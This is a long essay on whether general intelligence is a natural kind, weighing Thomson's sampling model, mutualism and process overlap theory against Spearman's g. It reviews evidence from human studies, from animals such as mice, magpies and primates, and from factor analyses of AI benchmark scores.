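Suppose someone throws twenty dice and adds up the spots, then leaves five of them on the table, throws sixteen others, and adds up those twenty-one. If she repeats this many times, the two totals will correlate at about 0.24 because they share five dice. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used overlaps like this to simulate schoolboys' marks on ten tests. He had 145 dice and decided which ones counted towards each test. No die counted towards more than five tests, so none was a general factor. Thomson and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each imaginary boy. The marks still passed the check that Spearman used to detect a general factor.

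Spearman thought the arrangement was contrived, and Thomson agreed that it was not random. But he argued that Spearman's check could not distinguish overlapping causes from a general cause. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction.

Thomson later found that random overlaps between tests would produce the same correlations. In *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (1951), he imagines a mind with a great many small elements, called bonds, some of which might be inherited and others learned. Each test draws on a random share of them.

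Suppose there are 10,000 elements, whose strengths vary from person to person independently and by equal amounts, and a test score is the total strength of the elements that the test uses. A vocabulary test uses 64 per cent of them and an arithmetic test 49 per cent. On average, arithmetic will use 49 per cent of vocabulary's 6,400 elements, so the tests will share 3,136. As with the dice, the correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

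3,136 ÷ √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56

More generally, if two tests use shares p and q of N elements, they have about pqN in common, and the expected correlation is

pqN ÷ √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

With a puzzle test that uses 36 per cent of the elements and a memory test that uses 25 per cent, the correlations are:

| | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56 | √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 | √(0.64 × 0.25) = 0.40 |
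| Arithmetic | | √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42 | √(0.49 × 0.25) = 0.35 |
| Puzzles | | | √(0.36 × 0.25) = 0.30 |

The one-factor model with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 gave the same six correlations, because each share here is the square of a loading. A psychologist who has only the correlations can't tell whether vocabulary is a good measure of one general ability or just uses a lot of the mind.

Thomson attributed the orderly correlations to a mind with "hardly any structure", rather than to a single cause as Spearman did. A bodily measurement has to be of a particular part, such as an arm or a leg, but a mental test can draw on almost any combination of elements. If those elements came in fixed blocks, like limbs, the correlations would no longer follow the same pattern.

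Spearman objected that averaging over so many elements would make everyone equal. Suppose there are a million elements, each found in half the population, and having one makes a person no more likely to have another. About nineteen people in twenty would then have between 499,000 and 501,000 of them. Thomson replied that people, like tests, can be rich or poor in elements, through heredity or opportunity. But this reply brings back something like g. If people rich in some elements tend to be rich in the rest, the elements are no longer independent, and whatever makes those people rich in elements is a common cause of their scores.

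Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, argues that Thomson merely restated Spearman's theory by cutting general intelligence into small pieces, since an element that can help with any test is already a piece of general ability. Tredoux is right that the algebra is the same. But a million independent pieces are not a single property like gold's atomic number, and finding one of them in a person is no evidence that she has another.

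Thomson's explanation is therefore the closest of the rivals to the conventional account. Nothing holds the elements together, and "general intelligence" is just a name for their total. Two large sets of tests would still rank people in nearly the same order, because each would draw on most of the elements. But someone has to decide which elements belong in the total, and the model gives no reason to stop at those that IQ tests use.

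### Abilities that help one another grow

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) introduces mutualism, the theory that abilities correlate because they help one another grow. For example, a child with a good short-term memory finds it easier to learn new strategies, and good strategies help her make better use of her memory. The paper compares this to lakes. An ecologist might find that lakes with clear water also have more plants and more species of fish. She could explain this by how the water, plants and fish affect one another, without supposing that good lakes have more of some general lake energy.

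Their model adapts equations that biologists use for populations of animals. With only two abilities, x₁ and x₂, the first grows at the rate

a₁x₁(K₁ − x₁ + mx₂) ÷ K₁

Here a₁ sets the speed of growth, and m measures how much each ability helps the other. The constant K₁ is the level x₁ would reach without that help, and it depends on resources such as the size of the relevant part of the brain. The equation for x₂ has the same form.

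Growth stops when the expression in brackets reaches zero, which happens when

x₁ = K₁ + mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + mx₁

Substituting each of these into the other gives the adult levels:

x₁ = (K₁ + mK₂) ÷ (1 − m²) and x₂ = (K₂ + mK₁) ÷ (1 − m²)

Suppose x₁ is memory, x₂ is language and m is 0.3. A child with 10 units of resources for each will reach about 14.3 in both. Another child, with 12 units for memory and 10 for language, will reach about 16.5 in memory and 14.9 in language. The second child ends up better at language than the first, although both had the same resources for it.

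This is enough to produce a correlation. Suppose K₁ and K₂ are unrelated across people and each has a variance of 1. The factor 1 ÷ (1 − m²) doesn't affect the correlation, so we can ignore it. The covariance of K₁ + mK₂ and K₂ + mK₁ is then 2m, and each has a variance of 1 + m², so

correlation = 2m ÷ (1 + m²)

When m is 0.3, this is 0.6 ÷ 1.09, or about 0.55.

With more abilities, much weaker links have the same effect. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities. When they gave the abilities unrelated resources and no links, the correlations were close to zero. When they set every link to 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5, and a model with one general factor fitted the data well. The result hardly changed when the links varied in strength and about 5 per cent were harmful. Stronger links within groups of four abilities produced a hierarchy like Carroll's,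 with four group factors and a general factor above them.

In this model, people can reach the same high score in different ways. One may have exceptional resources for memory, another for language, and a third may have no weak point. The total of a person's resources predicts her scores, but it is only a sum, not a separate thing inside her. The model also offers another explanation of why vocabulary tests load so highly on g. An ability can have a high loading because it helps many others or because many others help it, and the second could be true of vocabulary.

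Mutualism fits the cluster-kind account best. Abilities that help each other develop are linked by the kind of mechanism Boyd required, and a person can lack almost any one of them and keep most of the rest. The inspector would also have some reason to expect an untested human ability to be in line with the others, if it had developed alongside them.

### Shared bottlenecks

Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, build on Thomson's idea that tests overlap by saying more about what they share. They distinguish executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, from specialised processes, which deal with one sort of material, such as words or shapes. A vocabulary test and a spatial puzzle use different specialised processes but some of the same executive ones, so their scores correlate. Burgoyne (2022) explains that tests of the same ability also share specialised processes,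 which is why similar tests form groups.

The executive processes act as a bottleneck. In a simplified version of the theory, a person's chance of solving a problem is the chance that her executive processes succeed multiplied by the chance that her specialised processes do. If the executive part is 0.3, her chance of solving a spatial puzzle can't exceed 0.3 even with perfect spatial skill, and her other scores will suffer too. If it is 0.95, her scores depend mainly on her specialised skills and can differ widely. This would explain why abilities tend to correlate more strongly among low scorers than among high scorers.

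Kovacs and Conway simulated data from a version of the theory that included no single general ability, and a model with a general factor at the top still fitted the data. They therefore treat IQ as an index of several abilities, much as socio-economic status is an index of income, education and occupation (Kovacs and Conway, 2019). A pay rise improves someone's status, but status is not a separate thing that causes the pay rise.

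*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) describes several executive processes, which different tests use in different combinations. The theory therefore supports a cluster kind, and in particular Khalidi's version, in which a few core capacities contribute to many others. If researchers found that the executive processes were really a single process that every test used, the same evidence would support an essentialist who said that this process was general intelligence.

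### Attempts to tell the models apart

Correlations collected at one time are a poor way to choose between these explanations. *Measuring mental capacity* compares a modern version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and concludes that they are statistically indistinguishable, though they imply very different things about the brain. When all the links between abilities are equal, mutualism gives the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. But other versions of mutualism, such as one in which each ability helps only the next in a circle, differ from every factor model.

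*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking beyond correlations. Each person can be represented as a point whose coordinates are their expected scores on four tests, with luck averaged out. If g is the only thing that affects those expected scores, all the points lie on a straight line, whereas if thousands of independent elements affect them, the points can lie anywhere. But most g theorists also believe in lasting skills specific to each test, which would push people off the line too.

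Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, argue for modelling intelligence as a network of abilities linked directly to one another, with no g above them. In 2019 Kees-Jan Kan and two colleagues reported that a network fitted data from a widely used adult IQ test better than models with g did. This is encouraging for mutualism but far from decisive, because fifteen tests allow 105 possible links and the software can keep whichever ones fit the data. A link between two tests could also come from a process they share, as Kovacs and Conway would expect.

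Following the same people over time gives better evidence, because mutualism predicts that a person who is good at one thing will later improve faster at another. Psychologists tested the vocabulary and reasoning of 785 people aged 14 to 25, and retested 566 of them about eighteen months later. People with higher initial scores on either ability improved more on the other. A model in which each ability affected growth in the other fitted these changes better than one in which g drove both. However, the study covered only two abilities, and something outside the model, such as a good school, could have improved one before the other.

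#### Brain damage

According to Kovacs and Conway, damage to one part of the brain can impair spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, while damage elsewhere can do the reverse. They argue that if a person used a single ability for both vocabulary and spatial puzzles, an injury should not impair only one of them. A g theorist can answer that the injury damaged a specialised ability and spared g. Kovacs and Conway accept this kind of answer for some other evidence, such as the different average profiles of men and women, but they find it unconvincing here because g does not seem to be located in any one part of the brain.

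John Protzko and Roberto Colom reviewed the evidence from brain lesions in 2021. Since damage to a small area of the cortex usually causes a local deficit, they looked for models in which one ability can decline without the others. They thought the best fits were Thomson's model and one in which g and the specialised abilities each affect test scores directly. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, by contrast, had counted local deficits against Thomson's model, because they expected scores on tests with so many shared elements to fall together. Whether this objection holds depends on where the elements are. A lesion that destroyed a tenth of them at random would affect every test, but one that destroyed a tenth lying close together might affect only a few.

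Local deficits are a problem for mutualism too, if abilities keep depending on one another. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that this dependence is limited to childhood. Short-term memory may be essential for learning a skill, for example, but unnecessary once the skill is automatic. This is plausible, but their growth equation doesn't include it. If an injury halved the memory resources of the person with 10 units of each, the equation predicts that her memory would eventually fall by 38 per cent and her language by about 12 per cent. To explain a purely local deficit, the model needs links that weaken with age.

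#### Training and schooling

Teaching people one skill and testing them on others is a weak way to separate the theories, because mutualism predicts only a small effect on the other skills. In the model with sixteen abilities, a lasting gain of one unit in the resources for one ability would raise that ability by about 1.14 units and each of the others by 0.19. A boost that left the resources unchanged would fade, because adult levels don't depend on where growth starts. So finding that memory training improved only memory wouldn't refute mutualism, and a small general improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance.

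Schooling lasts much longer than any training experiment. Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten other tests at about 70. People with more schooling did better at 70 than their childhood scores alone would predict. A model in which schooling improved particular skills fitted the results better than one in which it raised g. This suggests that schooling improves scores without raising a single general ability, though such an ability could still exist and be hard to change. The result doesn't favour mutualism either, because under mutualism, improving some skills should indirectly improve the rest.

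Score gains between generations have been just as uneven. Kovacs and Conway report that scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract puzzles, have risen by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation. Vocabulary and mental arithmetic have gained only 2 or 3 points in half a century. Both kinds of test load substantially on g, so a rise in g alone could not have produced such different gains, and something more specific must also have changed.

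#### Twins

The best evidence for a single cause comes from twins. Identical twins are more alike genetically than fraternal twins, so researchers can compare the two groups to estimate how far genes explain the correlation between two tests. If genes and upbringing both affect scores through g, each should affect the tests in the same proportions. Matthew Panizzon and colleagues tested this in 2014 on middle-aged American men. A model with g at the top fitted better than models in which genes and environment affected the tests by separate routes, and they estimated the heritability of g at 86 per cent.

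However, mutualism could produce the same pattern. If genes accounted for the same share of the differences in every resource, genetic and environmental differences would spread through the same links and affect the tests in the same proportions. A researcher would then find a highly heritable general factor even though nobody in the population had a general ability.

Finding the single cause would be more persuasive. Van der Maas and colleagues say the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with g. No known candidate comes close. The condition of the brain's white matter, which carries signals between regions, is among the more promising, but Kovacs and Conway report that it explains only about 10 per cent of the variance in g. A single cause may still be undiscovered, though each failed candidate makes that a little less likely.

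Akbay contrasts psychologists' circular way of checking their tests with the history of the thermometer. Early thermometers responded to air pressure as well as temperature. Physicists used each improved thermometer to understand temperature better, then used what they had learned to build a better one. Psychologists have refined their tests for a century, but with little help so far from a theory of what the tests measure.

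### g as a bridge

Curry (2021), in *g as bridge model*, accepts most of the mutualist theory but thinks g can still explain something, rather than being only a by-product that needs explaining. He considers g a poor measure of both how the brain works and what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, but a good model of the relationship between the two.

Curry's main example of a brain function is working memory, which people use to keep a phone number in mind while they look for a pen. Its capacity correlates with fluid reasoning at 0.6 to 0.8, so some psychologists have hoped to reduce intelligence to it. But its correlation with g as a whole is only 0.3 to 0.6. A psychologist can also measure one person's working memory capacity without testing anyone else, whereas a g score only compares that person with other people. Curry concludes that calling working memory "intelligence" would teach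 psychologists nothing new about working memory and would hide much of what they want to understand about intelligence.

A bridge model, as Curry uses the term, leaves out whatever in each of two things has no bearing on the other. As such a model, g leaves out the details of how memory, language and reasoning interact, as well as sorts of cleverness that IQ tests do not cover, such as the knowledge of herbal remedies that families value in Usenge. It keeps the part of human cognition that certain societies recognise and reward as intelligence. Curry's position therefore combines two of the accounts of kinds. The interacting abilities could form a cluster kind, while which of them people call intelligence depends on what they value.

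This lets him explain why g predicts success at school and work. Schools and employers reward people for being able to do things they value, not for brain efficiency itself. Curry therefore expects g to predict success better than any direct measure of cognitive functioning could. If a brain scan predicted exam results better than an IQ test did, that would count against his explanation.

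## General intelligence in other animals

If general intelligence is a natural kind, it should exist in other animals, not only in humans, where psychologists first described it. Animals such as mice offer a test of this because no school or employer has rewarded them for the abilities that IQ tests measure.

Biologists have some reason to doubt that it will. Natural selection can give an animal a separate routine for each problem its ancestors faced repeatedly. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes digging wasps, which measure a hole before putting a larva and its prey into it. A wasp interrupted partway through has to start again from the beginning. An animal with only such routines could be good at some tasks and bad at others in any combination.

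Researchers can look for general intelligence by comparing individuals of the same species or the averages of different species, and the two methods may give different results. Suppose lemurs average 2 points on each of two tests, macaques 5 and chimpanzees 8, but within each species an animal's score on one test doesn't predict its score on the other. A single dimension would then describe the differences between the species' averages, but not the differences between individual chimpanzees.

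### Mice, dogs and magpies

In 2003 Louis Matzel and his colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks: linking a signal with something frightening, avoiding something unpleasant, running a maze, telling smells apart and finding their way in a pool of water. According to *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, the tasks made different demands on the senses and muscles, and the mice came from a genetically varied strain so that they would differ more. Scores on all the tasks correlated positively, and one factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in the scores.

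Arden and Adams (2016), in *A general intelligence factor in dogs*, tested 68 border collies on finding their way round barriers in four layouts, following a person's pointing, and choosing between two quantities. A model with a general factor above three narrower ones fitted the scores best, but the general factor accounted for only 17 per cent of the variation.

Ashton, Ridley and colleagues (2018) found a much higher figure in *Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness*, which tested 56 wild Australian magpies on four tasks. The first principal component accounted for 64.6 per cent of the variance in the scores. In the first task, a magpie had to reach cheese inside a transparent cylinder by going round to the open end instead of pecking at the wall. In the second, it had to learn whether the cheese was under a light blue or a dark blue lid, and in the third, the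 next day, the colours swapped roles. The fourth tested spatial memory using a board with eight covered wells.

These percentages are easy to misread. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first principal component accounts for

share of variance = (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

With five unrelated tests, the first component already explains 20 per cent of the variance, and chance pushes that share higher in a small sample. Correlations of just 0.225 between the tests would raise it to 38 per cent. The magpies' figure is more impressive, since four tests would need correlations of about 0.53 to produce it.

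The percentage of variation that the first component accounts for is, on its own, weak evidence of general intelligence. *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* reports six correlations among four abilities in pheasants. Two are negative, and the average is about 0.03. The first component still accounts for 35 per cent of the variation, almost as much as in Matzel's mice, even though the pheasants show no positive manifold.

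### A low average correlation

The correlations themselves are safer evidence. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) collected 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive abilities in animals. The average was 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). They conclude that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak.

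A correlation of 0.185 means that scores on one test account for about 3 per cent of the variance in scores on another. If two biologists each chose five different tests, their totals would correlate at only 0.53. They would need 84 tests each to reach 0.95, so the choice of tests matters far more for animals than for people. Yet five tests that all correlated at 0.185 would produce a first component that accounted for 35 per cent of the variance, which helps to explain why so many studies have reported a general factor.

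The true correlations between abilities could be higher than 0.185, because noise in animals' scores weakens the observed correlations. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* found that pheasants' scores on similar colour problems were mostly only weakly related. If a bird's success with one pair of colours is a poor guide to its success with another pair, it is unlikely to predict the bird's spatial memory well. Under Spearman's correction, if two measurements of the same ability correlated at only 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.185 between different abilities would correspond to a true one of 0.37.

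Conditions in the wild may weaken the pattern further. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* found no significant correlations between tasks, and the first component explained only 20.4 per cent of the variance. Laboratory mice grow up in similar cages, whereas wild mice have different experiences and may get good at different things. Wild mice are also harder to test well, so a general factor could be absent in the wild or just harder to detect.

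### Appetite, fear and upbringing

Even a strong positive manifold might have little to do with intelligence. Every magpie task used mozzarella as the reward, and Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, asks whether the factor behind the scores is cognitive or motivational. A bird that badly wants cheese may concentrate harder on every task. Ashton and colleagues found that birds from larger groups did better without spending longer on the tasks. This is some evidence against the motivational explanation, but birds that spend the same time on a task can still differ in motivation.

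Among marmosets and their relatives, females have outperformed males at solving problems. According to Burkart and colleagues, the males are less interested in food and keep a closer watch for danger. When researchers accounted for whether the males were paying attention to the test, the males did as well as the females.

Matzel's laboratory has done the most to address this problem. In 2006 it compared the general factor in 43 mice with 21 other measures, including running speed, balance and reactions to stress. Neither fear nor fitness explained the factor, but mice that explored more tended to score higher on it. A drug that reduced anxiety made mice explore more but did not improve their learning, so calmness alone does not seem to explain the mouse results.

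Another difficulty with the magpie study is that group size, which ranged from 3 to 12 birds, was the best predictor of adults' scores on all four tasks. Ashton and colleagues suggest that the demands of living in a large group help a young magpie's mind develop. If they are right, group size could produce a general factor by changing four separate abilities at once, as the lead in the imagined children's drinking water could.

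The young magpies' scores do not settle this. The birds showed no general factor 100 days after leaving the nest, but they did at 200 and 300 days. Mutualism predicts a pattern like this, since abilities that help one another grow should become more correlated over time. But four unconnected abilities that all benefited from company would produce it too. The samples were also tiny, with 15 birds at 200 days and 10 at 300.

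Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, gave magpies three tasks with objects and a social task in which they had to learn where food was by watching another bird. Scores on the three object tasks were correlated with each other but not with scores on the social task. The general factor in the first study may therefore have been general only across the kinds of task that study included.

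### Do some species have more of it?

Comparisons between species seem more favourable to general intelligence. In 2011 Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland used published reports on 62 primate species to count how often observers had seen members of each species invent new behaviour, learn from others, use tools, extract hidden food and deceive one another. A single factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variance across species. Species that scored high on it also tended to have larger brains and do better in laboratory learning experiments.

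This is good evidence that these behaviours go together across primates, but the 65 per cent is not comparable with a figure for humans. The sample ran from lemurs to great apes, and a wide range strengthens correlations. Shoe size and vocabulary, for example, correlate more strongly among schoolchildren of all ages than among children of the same age. Related species are also not independent evidence. Chimpanzees and bonobos are alike partly because they inherited the same traits from a recent ancestor, so they count as less than two separate pieces of evidence.

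In 1982 the British psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that all non-human vertebrates, from goldfish to chimpanzees, are equally intelligent, and that humans alone are more intelligent, because they have language. When a goldfish learns more slowly than a rat, it may be because it sees the test lights badly, finds the apparatus awkward or cares less about the food. Macphail called such influences contextual variables. His hypothesis is difficult to refute, because a researcher would have to show that the goldfish still does worse under every combination of lights, apparatus and rewards.

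Burkart and colleagues accept that this problem affects every comparison between species but think it affects some tasks less. In reversal learning, an animal first learns, say, that food is under the blue lid. The experimenter then moves the food under the other lid and measures how long the animal takes to adjust. Poor eyesight should already slow the first stage. Among marmosets, how long an animal took in the first stage did not predict how well it coped with the switch. An earlier comparison of 24 groups of primates also found that, of nine sorts of task, reversal learning was the most closely related to the general factor. An animal could still adjust slowly because it is stubborn or easily frustrated, so reversal learning leaves less room for Macphail's explanation but doesn't rule it out.

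If Macphail were right, general intelligence might be a better candidate for a natural kind, because every vertebrate would have the same capacity, much as every gold atom has 79 protons. Factor analysis would not detect this capacity, just as it would not detect a g that every person had in equal measure.

### Toddlers and chimpanzees

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and her colleagues compared species directly by giving 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were physical, such as keeping track of hidden food, comparing quantities and choosing a tool. Others were social, such as learning a solution by watching, following someone's gaze and understanding pointing. The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and both did better than the orangutans. On the social tasks, the children did better than both ape species.

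Whether a toddler is more intelligent than a chimpanzee therefore depends on how much weight social tasks get. The social result may exaggerate the difference, because the experimenters were human and only the children were watching a member of their own species. But that objection does not apply to the physical tasks, where the children had no lead despite their much larger brains.

A later analysis of the same scores tested whether individuals who did well on some tasks also did well on the rest. It found two factors among the chimpanzees and three among the children, but no general factor in either group. This is weak evidence against general intelligence in chimpanzees, because the tests also failed to detect a general factor in children, who do show one on other tests. Some tasks may have been too easy or too hard to distinguish between individuals.

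William Hopkins and two colleagues then gave 13 of the tasks to 99 chimpanzees and did find a general factor, with a heritability of about 53 per cent. Their result depended partly on whether they "rotated" the factors, as statisticians often do, so that each test is linked mainly with one factor. The general factor was present in the unrotated solution but seemed to disappear after rotation.

*A Modular Mind?* pooled results from 17 tasks and 99 animals of seven primate species, and found no general factor. Burkart and colleagues reply that studies of this sort have too few animals per species to find a factor within a species, and too few species to find one between them. Species also have habits that affect particular tasks. Chimpanzees and orangutans are keener to get at hidden food than gorillas and bonobos, and this may help them with some puzzles but not others.

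### The case for general intelligence in animals

Burkart and colleagues argue that the evidence does not fit the view of an animal's mind as a set of specialised routines. If each species had evolved routines for its own problems, some species should be good at tools and others at learning from companions, and there would be no reason for the same species to do well at everything. Primates that score high on the general factor also have larger brains, which a collection of specialised skills should not require, because such skills need very little brain tissue. These primates are also better at restraining an impulse, such as reaching straight for food behind a transparent barrier.

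Within species, their best evidence comes from mice. Mice that score high on the general factor tend to be better at ignoring distractions and keeping several things in mind. They also do better at harder problems, such as working out what a new item means by ruling out the familiar ones. In one experiment with 29 mice, training in working memory raised scores on the general factor. The benefit came mostly through better attention and was smaller when the training demanded less of it.

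That experiment is close to the one an essentialist would want, in which researchers change one property and see whether untrained abilities improve. It is small, but it supports a causal claim, which correlations alone cannot do. *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance* adds a possible mechanism. Among 60 mice, the general factor was related to the activity of genes for dopamine signalling in the prefrontal cortex, which mammals use for attention and working memory. Like Kovacs and Conway's theory of human test scores, these findings fit Khalidi's version of the cluster-kind account, unless attention and working memory turn out to be a single capacity.

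Burkart and colleagues also explain why a general factor might not appear in the test scores of a species that has general intelligence. Skills that an animal learns with effort can become automatic, as algebra does for a practised student. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not. If individuals specialise in different skills, their scores will not correlate, even though each used general intelligence to learn its own speciality.

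This explanation is plausible, but it could make the theory unfalsifiable, because a positive manifold would count as evidence of general intelligence and its absence as evidence that the animals had specialised. To avoid this, Burkart and colleagues propose testing animals with similar upbringings and leaving out skills that depend heavily on practice. They also propose having one species raise the young of another, because behaviour that the young pick up from their foster parents can't be an inherited routine.

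### The case against

The journal published 28 commentaries alongside the article. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that the article confuses how specialised a mental process is with how scores vary between animals. They consider general intelligence a statistical abstraction, not a trait that could evolve.

Arden and Zietsch (2017) state their objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Arden had previously found the general factor in border collies, so they object to what people infer from the correlations, not to the correlations themselves. They are also uneasy about ranking species by cognitive ability. A more recent paper, *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, found a common factor in dogs but treats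 it as only a statistical construct until further evidence shows that it deserves to be called general intelligence.

Burkart and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism, so they rely on evidence about attention, reasoning and brain size as well as correlations. Their case is stronger for mice than for other animals, because few researchers have done the same checks on primates. The link with brain size is more ambiguous than they suggest. If most regions of the brain tend to enlarge together, a species with a larger brain could be better at many specialised tasks without having any general ability.

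Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) think comparisons of intelligence across species are too centred on humans. Researchers tend to test animals on skills that people have and to assume that those skills go together in other species as they do in ours. But following a pointing finger, using tools and cooperating may each have evolved separately in response to a species' own surroundings. A bird that hides thousands of seeds may remember places better than a human experimenter but be unremarkable in other ways. *Coexistence of general intelligence and specialized modules* (2017), one of the original commentaries, supports Burkart and colleagues' view that an animal can have both. This is hard to deny, so the disagreement is about how much of an animal's behaviour each explains.

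There is little evidence so far that selection generally acts on a single cognitive ability. Among 22 female magpies, those with higher general cognitive scores raised more young to independence. But *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 studies, found that more than 70 per cent of 211 published relationships between cognitive measures and survival or reproduction were not statistically significant. Some real relationships may have been missed, because, as another recent review, *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*, stresses, it is hard to separate cognition from motivation and emotion in the field.

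### Crows, apes and octopuses

Much of the evidence concerns mammals, which could have inherited their general intelligence, if they have it, from one ancestor. *"Birdbrains" should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g* (2017) argues that Burkart and colleagues relied too heavily on mammals. Birds matter because their ancestors separated from those of mammals more than 300 million years ago, and they have no layered cortex like ours. New Caledonian crows nevertheless make hooked tools to pull insects out of wood. In 2020 Simone Pika and her colleagues reported that young ravens did about as well as great apes on most tasks in a version of Herrmann's tests. Octopuses are much more distantly related to mammals, and some carry coconut shell halves and later shelter inside them.

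Biologists call it convergence when unrelated animals evolve similar solutions, as birds, bats and insects did with wings. Learning how a bird's wing produces lift also teaches us something about bats, because the same physics applies to both, but learning how a bird replaces its feathers does not. "Wing" is therefore projectible for properties that follow from the task of flying, but not for those that follow from how a particular wing is built.

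Similar organs that evolved separately can also fail in different ways. People and octopuses, for example, separately evolved eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina. Someone who knew only human eyes could correctly predict that an octopus can find its prey by sight, but would be wrong to predict that it has a blind spot. Humans have one because their nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, whereas an octopus's fibres run behind. If intelligence is like this, similar achievements in a crow and an ape would support predictions about what else they can achieve, but not about how they will fail or what a brain injury will do to them.

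The essentialist can count crows and apes as one kind only if the same property explains the abilities of both. That property might be something that different brains can do, rather than a layered cortex, which it could not be. One candidate is holding information in mind and protecting it from distraction. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) discuss this possibility in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. Birds have a region that functions much like the prefrontal cortex but evolved separately, and it might give rise to a general factor in them too. Song sparrows seem not to fit, because they have the region but have not shown a clear general factor. In mice, attention training improved several abilities together. If impairing the region in pigeons similarly made all their abilities decline together, the essentialist would have some real support.

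Even if two species have similar general factors, those factors could have different causes. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* notes a proposal that animals solve test problems mainly by association, while people are more likely to look for a rule. A magpie may slowly come to prefer the dark lid over many trials. A person would probably guess after two or three trials that the dark lid is always correct, and after the switch would need only one wrong choice to guess that the rule had reversed. Both species could show a positive manifold, but in magpies it would arise because some individuals form associations faster, and in people because some find rules faster.

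On a strict reading of Boyd's theory, that difference would put magpies and people in separate kinds. A defender of a single kind could answer that Boyd allowed for mechanisms outside the animal, and that similar pressures, such as scattered food and complex social groups, kept the same abilities together in crows and apes. This answer works only if those pressures favour the whole cluster, because abilities they don't favour could be lost in one lineage and not in another. For Khalidi, the kind depends on shared core capacities, which the pigeon research could help to identify.

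On the conventional account, there need not be a single correct way to group animals. A conservationist who wants to know which species will cope with a new city may reasonably group crows with monkeys, because both find new ways to get food. A neurologist testing a drug that acts on the prefrontal cortex will group monkeys with mice. Both groupings can be right because they serve different purposes.

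Studies of fish and octopuses could further test all three accounts. A 2021 study of cleaner fish, which eat parasites off other fish, found no evidence of general intelligence. If fish in general lacked a general factor while mammals and birds both had one, mammals and birds would probably have evolved it independently, and it would look less like an accident of mammalian history. One species is far too few to show that the result holds for fish in general. Isolated clever feats are also too little evidence of general intelligence in octopuses. Researchers would need to give many octopuses a varied set of tasks, check that the scores were not due to hunger or boldness, and then find out whether whatever links their abilities resembles anything in a mammal or a bird.

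## Is there a general factor in AI systems?

To look for a general factor in AI, researchers use Spearman's method with models in place of pupils and benchmarks in place of tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, such as competition mathematics problems or bugs to fix in real software. Researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, correlate the columns, and check how much of the variation one factor can account for. The comparison is imperfect because AI models, unlike children, are designed by people who know the popular benchmarks and work to improve the models' scores on them.

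Early studies found different numbers of factors. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and three colleagues, including Andrew Conway, who co-developed process overlap theory, found three factors in the performance of 29 language models: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance in 591 models' scores on 12 benchmarks. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it general achievement, because it was more like people's acquired knowledge than their ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

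### Stronger than in people

Most later studies also find one large factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, more than the 40 to 60 per cent that Krakauer gives as typical for people. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for almost 70 per cent of the variance in another data set, although up to three factors were larger than chance would produce.

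Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two on mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If every pair correlated at 0.68, the averages of two non-overlapping sets of eight benchmarks would correlate at about 0.94. The choice of benchmarks therefore seems to matter little for ranking models of all ages and sizes.

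A separate analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, finds that the first principal component captures about half the variance. This is lower than the other figures partly because the first component's share falls as benchmarks are added, even if their average correlation stays the same. With an average correlation of 0.5, it captures 60 per cent of the variance in five benchmarks but only 51 per cent in forty. The second component is barely larger than chance would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

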